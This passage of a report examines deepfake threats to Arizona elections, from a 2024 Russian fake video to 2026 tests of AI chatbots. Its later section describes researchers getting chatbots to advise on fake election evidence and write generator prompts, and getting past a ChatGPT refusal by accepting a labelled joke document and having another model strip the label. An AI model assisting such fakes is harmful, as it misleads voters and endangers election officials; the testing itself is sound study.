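In August 2024, nearly 300 people, including county election officials and IT staff, took part in a statewide exercise in Georgia on cyber and physical security, according to the Secretary of State's *Secretary Raffensperger Brings Together Nearly 300 State Election Officials for Election Security Event* (2024). That is about twice the highest attendance figure for Mesa. The organisers of the Arizona exercise hoped to hold a similar one in Michigan within weeks of the May session for journalists.

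The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, held five exercises in five states during the spring and summer of 2024 and published its findings that October in *Preparing for Artificial Intelligence and Other Challenges to Election Administration*. Like Harris and colleagues, it found that AI mostly made existing problems worse. It identified eight types of threat and recommended ways to address them.

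The centre was clearer than the planner about what election offices should leave to others. It said that responding to a fake that makes a politician seem to say something damaging is largely outside an election official's job, and it advised journalists to cover such fakes cautiously, if at all. But when false information concerns when, where or how to vote, it told officials to "flood the zone" with correct information through government, community, technology and media partners. The distinction is sensible, but the advice was published in October, too late for most offices to build into their training for November.

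Most states do not seem to have had a programme specifically for deepfakes. According to CyberScoop, CNN asked election officials in all 50 states about their plans, and 33 replied. Fewer than half of those, so at most 16, cited specific training, policies or programmes, though some of the 17 that did not reply may also have had them. A state without such a programme may still have been prepared, since call-backs and multifactor authentication protect against older kinds of fraud as well as deepfakes.

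Governing, citing the Brennan Center, reported that 14 states had also passed laws against misleading election deepfakes since the start of 2024. Arizona's law restricts deepfakes of candidates and allows civil penalties, according to the Arizona Attorney General's *Protecting Arizona Voters From AI-generated Election Misinformation*, but most of the fakes in Mesa imitated election officials.

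## The November 2024 election and developments to 2026

On 3 November 2024, two days before the election, Mira Terada posted a fake video on X that targeted Fontes. In it, she interviewed an anonymous man who claimed to be his former aide. The man said that state leaders planned to rig the election for Kamala Harris by removing Trump supporters from the voter rolls at random and tampering with overseas ballots, according to Thompson (2024), who examined it for the fact-checking site Lead Stories in *FAKE Video Does NOT Show Actual Insider Saying Arizona Plans To Rig Election For Harris*. The video did not imitate a candidate or a real official. The red letters "FBI" in a corner of the picture stood for the Foundation to Battle Injustice, the Moscow-based organisation that Terada heads.

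### The Russian video

Darren Linvill, who co-directs the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University, attributed the video to Russia the same day. He linked Terada's foundation to Storm-1516, a Russian propaganda group, and noted that three accounts had shared her post within five minutes of one another. WFAA's *Whistleblower video alleging Arizona vote rigging is part of Russian disinformation campaign* (2024) cites Microsoft as saying that the group typically films fake journalists and whistleblowers, then spreads their claims through sham news sites. Storm-1516 had also made a fake video of someone destroying ballots in Bucks County, Pennsylvania. It resembled a fake from the Mesa exercise that showed an official from an election nonprofit throwing ballots in the garbage.

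Thompson ran the Arizona video through TrueMedia.org's detection tools. Three of them detected substantial evidence that AI had generated the audio, and a human analyst confirmed signs of manipulation. This is reasonable evidence, though detection tools make mistakes. It probably made little difference whether the voice was synthetic, because nobody knew what the anonymous informant was supposed to sound like, and an actor could have read the same script.

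Fontes called the video a "stupid, ham-handed attempt" by foreign adversaries to influence the election, and "completely false, fake and fraudulent". X suspended Terada's account. On 4 November, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, said in a joint statement with the FBI and CISA that Russian actors had manufactured and amplified the video, and that Fontes had already refuted it (ODNI, 2024). The agencies did not mention AI. They also warned that Russia's fakes could incite violence, including against election officials.

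The Mesa exercise had prepared officials for only part of this. Participants had practised responding to false stories about elections, but they mainly learned to check suspicious messages by calling back and using code words, among other methods. Terada's video did not ask election staff to do anything, so there was no one to call back. Fontes's quick denial is little evidence of the training's effect, because any secretary of state accused of rigging an election would deny it.

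The denial also had a weakness, because voters who already thought Fontes was dishonest had little reason to believe him. The three agencies advised voters to look to trusted official sources, particularly state and local election officials, but here the official source was the man the video accused. A statement from agencies outside Arizona was probably more convincing to those voters, if they trusted the federal government.

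There appears to be no public report of AI deceiving an Arizona election worker, in 2024 or since. The threats at the centre of the exercise, callers using cloned voices to ask for passwords or cite invented court orders, do not seem to have occurred. But the lack of reports is weak evidence, because an office that gave away a password might not announce it, and an employee who believed a good fake might never find out. Somebody may also have tried and a careful employee hung up, in which case the training may have helped without anyone reporting it.

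### How much deepfakes mattered in 2024

Most people who looked back on the 2024 election concluded that fears about AI had been exaggerated, though these conclusions are informed opinions rather than measurements. The R Street Institute's *AI and Elections* (2026) says the effects were far smaller than people had expected, and the Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* says deepfakes did not play a large role that year.

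In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world, drawing on a collection by the magazine Wired. They found no intent to deceive in half of them and judged that most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. Meta reported in December 2024 that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers had rated during that year's major elections.

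Neither figure measures how many votes changed. Wired collected only cases that people had noticed, and Meta, which has an interest in a low number, counted only what fact-checkers reviewed. More importantly for Arizona, both figures cover only material that the public saw, so neither would include a phone call to a county recorder in a cloned voice.

Before the election, Jon Bateman and Dean Jackson, researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, noted that the few documented attempts to influence politics with deepfakes had mostly been ineffective. Their 2024 study, which CyberScoop quoted in its article on the Arizona training, argued that realism is often not the main reason people believe something. Repetition, an appealing story, the apparent authority of the source, group loyalty and the viewer's state of mind can matter more.

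Arizona's history supports Bateman and Jackson's argument. In 2021 a real photograph with a false caption was enough to start a rumour about deleted election data, and the supposed insider of November 2024 repeated a story that many Arizonans had been hearing for four years. If Bateman and Jackson are right, better fakes will persuade few people who were not already inclined to believe them.

Bateman and Jackson's argument is much less convincing when the target is an election worker. An employee who gets a call from the secretary of state's office is deciding whether to follow an instruction, not which political story to believe. A cloned voice gives the caller apparent authority, which is one of the factors on their own list.

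A deepfake can put someone in danger even if it changes no votes. Lester Godsey, Maricopa County's chief information security officer, told CyberScoop that his county had learned "first-hand" that social media posts can be a sign of physical threats as well as cyberattacks. Studies of how much deepfakes persuade voters would not measure this harm.

Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center hoped officials would take home the importance of "basic things", such as securing their communications, verifying their social media accounts, reporting imitation accounts and using multifactor authentication. These measures also protect an office from ordinary phishing, so they were worth teaching even if the deepfake threat was exaggerated. An exercise about plain email fraud could have taught much of the same, but Norden thought the deepfakes were useful because they moved the problem out of "the realm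 of science fiction" for the people in the room.

### Whether the training spreads distrust

After two days of fakes, Dana Lewis had said she learned to trust no one. Training or publicity about deepfakes could partly achieve an attacker's aim if it makes people doubt everything.

The closest experiments give some support to this worry. John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow tested warnings about deepfakes in two online survey experiments (*The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, 2022). The warnings made participants more likely to think the videos they watched were fake, even when the videos were real, and did not make them better at spotting manipulated ones.

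In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians benefit from falsely calling real scandals misinformation. They ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, who read about or watched real political scandals and then saw a made-up response from the politician. Politicians who claimed the story was misinformation kept more support than those who apologised or said nothing. The claim worked when the evidence was a written report but mostly failed when it was a video, and it did not reduce people's general trust in the media.

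That last result is reassuring but may not hold for long, because the participants answered before convincing AI video was widely available. A politician caught on camera in 2026 can more believably claim that the footage is fake. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), the political scientist Sarah Kreps said that constant vigilance can become "tiring" and lead people to assume content is fake until someone proves otherwise. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, said that viewers who know an ad is synthetic may still feel worse about the person in it.

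All of these experiments and comments concern the public, not trained election staff. A voter watching a video at home usually has no way to check it, while a county employee can phone the person who supposedly sent a message. A warning alone only makes people suspicious, but the participants in Mesa also practised a way to resolve their doubts, so the effect on them was probably different. Still, nobody appears to have tested election workers in this way, and too much suspicion could do more harm in an election office than at home.

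The Mesa exercise probably had little effect on public trust in Arizona's elections, which was already low among Republicans a year earlier. The publicity could have lowered trust slightly, but its effect would be hard to separate from that of years of false claims about fraud.

### The loss of federal support

All three agencies that exposed the Russian video in 2024 have since cut back their election security work. CISA lost about a third of its staff after Trump returned to office, the administration gutted ODNI's Foreign Malign Influence Center, and the FBI reduced its election security work, according to an August 2026 PBS report by Landers and Adams, *State voting officials join CISA security call with election 85 days away*. If someone released a similar video now, Arizona could not count on a federal statement the next day.

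Information sharing has also suffered. The Elections Infrastructure Information Sharing and Analysis Center (EI-ISAC) is the national body that offices should contact about a cloned voicemail, according to the scenario planner. It served local offices for free until the federal government cut its funding in March 2025, and it now offers some services to a limited number of paying members. In a letter that the Office of Senator Padilla (2026) published in September, two senior Democrats in Congress wrote that CISA had still not given the centre any of the more than $39.6 million that Congress had set aside for it. They worried mainly about poorly resourced offices that had not joined or could not afford to.

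In July 2026 the administration also fired members of the Election Assistance Commission, which had given Arizona's exercise its award (CyberScoop, *States are building their own election defense networks as federal support evaporates*).

Fontes openly broke with CISA on 10 August 2026, during a call that the agency's acting director, Nick Andersen, and another official held with state election officials. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin, whose department includes CISA, had recently threatened to prosecute election officials who did not cooperate with the administration. Fontes told the CISA officials "I don't trust you" and asked why he should, given what their boss had said. He confirmed the remarks to Votebeat for its article *'I don't trust you'* and added, "They don't work with us, they work against us."

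Accounts of what CISA offered on the call differ. Participants told Votebeat that the agency promised no concrete support for the November election. Landers and Adams reported that it committed to physical and cybersecurity assessments for offices that asked. They also reported that one secretary of state asked about tabletop exercises, security testing and intelligence briefings and got a noncommittal answer. Both accounts rely largely on unnamed participants, but it seems clear that CISA promised no one on the call the kind of federal help that Arizona had in Mesa.

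Not all other Democratic secretaries of state were as hostile as Fontes. Steve Hobbs of Washington called the conversation a "positive step", but Steve Simon of Minnesota said that states were "almost entirely on their own".

Fontes's distrust had affected his decisions well before the call. After someone hacked an Arizona elections web portal in 2025, he told state authorities but broke with usual practice by not telling the federal government, according to latestnewstodays' *State officials say the Trump administration has been absent on election security*. His reasons are understandable, but other states are worse off when attacks go unreported. Jena Griswold, Colorado's secretary of state, said, "I can't tell you what we're missing," explaining that her office had built its own threat monitoring but could not see whether the same attack was happening elsewhere.

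Money alone might not repair the relationship between election officials and the federal government. Norden told Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that many election officials would now refuse federal help, partly because the people they used to work with had gone. Losing those contacts may also make impersonation harder to detect, since an official is more likely to notice that a caller sounds wrong if she has known the real CISA adviser for years.

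Norden said many states understood that they had to make up for what was lost. Local offices have received less of this help than state officials' accounts might suggest. In the Brennan Center's 2026 survey, 75% of local election officials reported no replacement resources from state or local government. Days before the midterms, researchers at a Georgetown University conference also called for more money and expertise for election offices and better coordination with AI companies (Bode and Groome, 2026, *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*).

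### What AI tools could do by 2026

Fakes became easier to make while federal support shrank. Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center tested popular AI chatbots on common falsehoods about elections, such as rigged voting machines and mass voter fraud. The testers posed as people who sympathised with the conspiracy theories and kept pressing the chatbots. Every chatbot disputed every theory, which surprised Norden, who had expected them to eventually agree with the user. But half of all responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation.

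The chatbots did much worse when asked to help make fakes. The testers first asked for advice on making convincing false evidence, and all the chatbots gave it. They then asked for a hundred prompts ready to paste into an image or video generator. Most refused, but Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, wrote them. When the testers used those prompts, every tool produced at least some deceptive material, and much of it was convincing.

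Safeguards sometimes failed in odd ways. Norden told Hendrix that ChatGPT refused to make a government document about a cover-up of election fraud, but offered a joke version from the "Department of Hypothetical Security", with a label saying it was fake. The testers accepted, then asked another ChatGPT model to remove the label and change the name to the Department of Homeland Security, which it did at once.

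Finally, the testers showed the chatbots AI-generated material and asked whether it was real. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that most chatbots could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves. Some invented stories about the events in the pictures or credited the pictures to real photographers. Ahmed and Doyle (2026) found in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* that only one company had made real safety improvements when the centre repeated its tests on six image generators in October.

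These tests measure what the tools will make, not how many people see or believe the results, so they do not refute Bateman and Jackson. But they strengthen the case for the simplest advice from Mesa. An election worker who is unsure whether a video of her boss is genuine would do better to phone the boss than to ask a chatbot, which may well give a wrong answer.

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a Russian-linked video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for Senate, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated its claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. The chatbots in the Brennan Center's study had done well on old conspiracy theories, about which there is plenty of correct information. New accusations are harder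 for chatbots because, in the first few days, there may be little online except the accusation.

### Arizona's 2026 election

Arizona's 2026 campaign had at least one dispute over alleged deepfakes. In September, social media images promoted a campaign called "Demócratas por Biggs" (Democrats for Biggs) in support of Andy Biggs, the Republican candidate for governor. Lorena Austin, a Democratic state representative, said the images were fake, according to Rummel and Barchenger (2026), in *Arizona Democratic lawmaker*. Like the Russian video two years earlier, the images were aimed at voters rather than election staff.

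One of the fakes from Mesa had become more plausible by October 2026. In 2023 the organisers had invented a post from Fontes's account warning that immigration officers would be near polling places. Hupka (2026) reported in *How Arizona will respond if federal agents show up at the polls* that Arizona's election officials were preparing for that possibility. Some Republican legislators had proposed a bill to make counties agree to have federal agents monitor voting sites, but it died. The Department of Homeland Security said that Immigration and Customs Enforcement did not plan to patrol the polls, but it did not rule out agents responding to threats or serving warrants nearby. A voting rights group trained hundreds of volunteers to watch for agents. An election office could therefore not dismiss such a post as absurd and would have to find out quickly whether agents were actually there.

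There appears to be no public account of an Arizona exercise using deepfakes in 2025 or 2026. Fontes's office may have continued the training without publicising it, as it seems to have done with some 2024 sessions.

Election security was central to Fontes's campaign for a second term. In a televised debate on 31 August, his Republican opponent, the state legislator Alexander Kolodin, sidestepped the question of whether Arizona's elections were secure and blamed Fontes for what he called an all-time low in public confidence. Fontes replied that the elections had been "safe and secure for a long time" and suggested that Kolodin consider his own part in any loss of faith (Fischer, 2026, *Fontes, Kolodin clash over Arizona election security*).

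Fontes won. On the morning after the election, with 83% of the expected vote reported, he led Kolodin by nearly 55% to 44%, according to Hupka. He will oversee the 2028 presidential election in Arizona.
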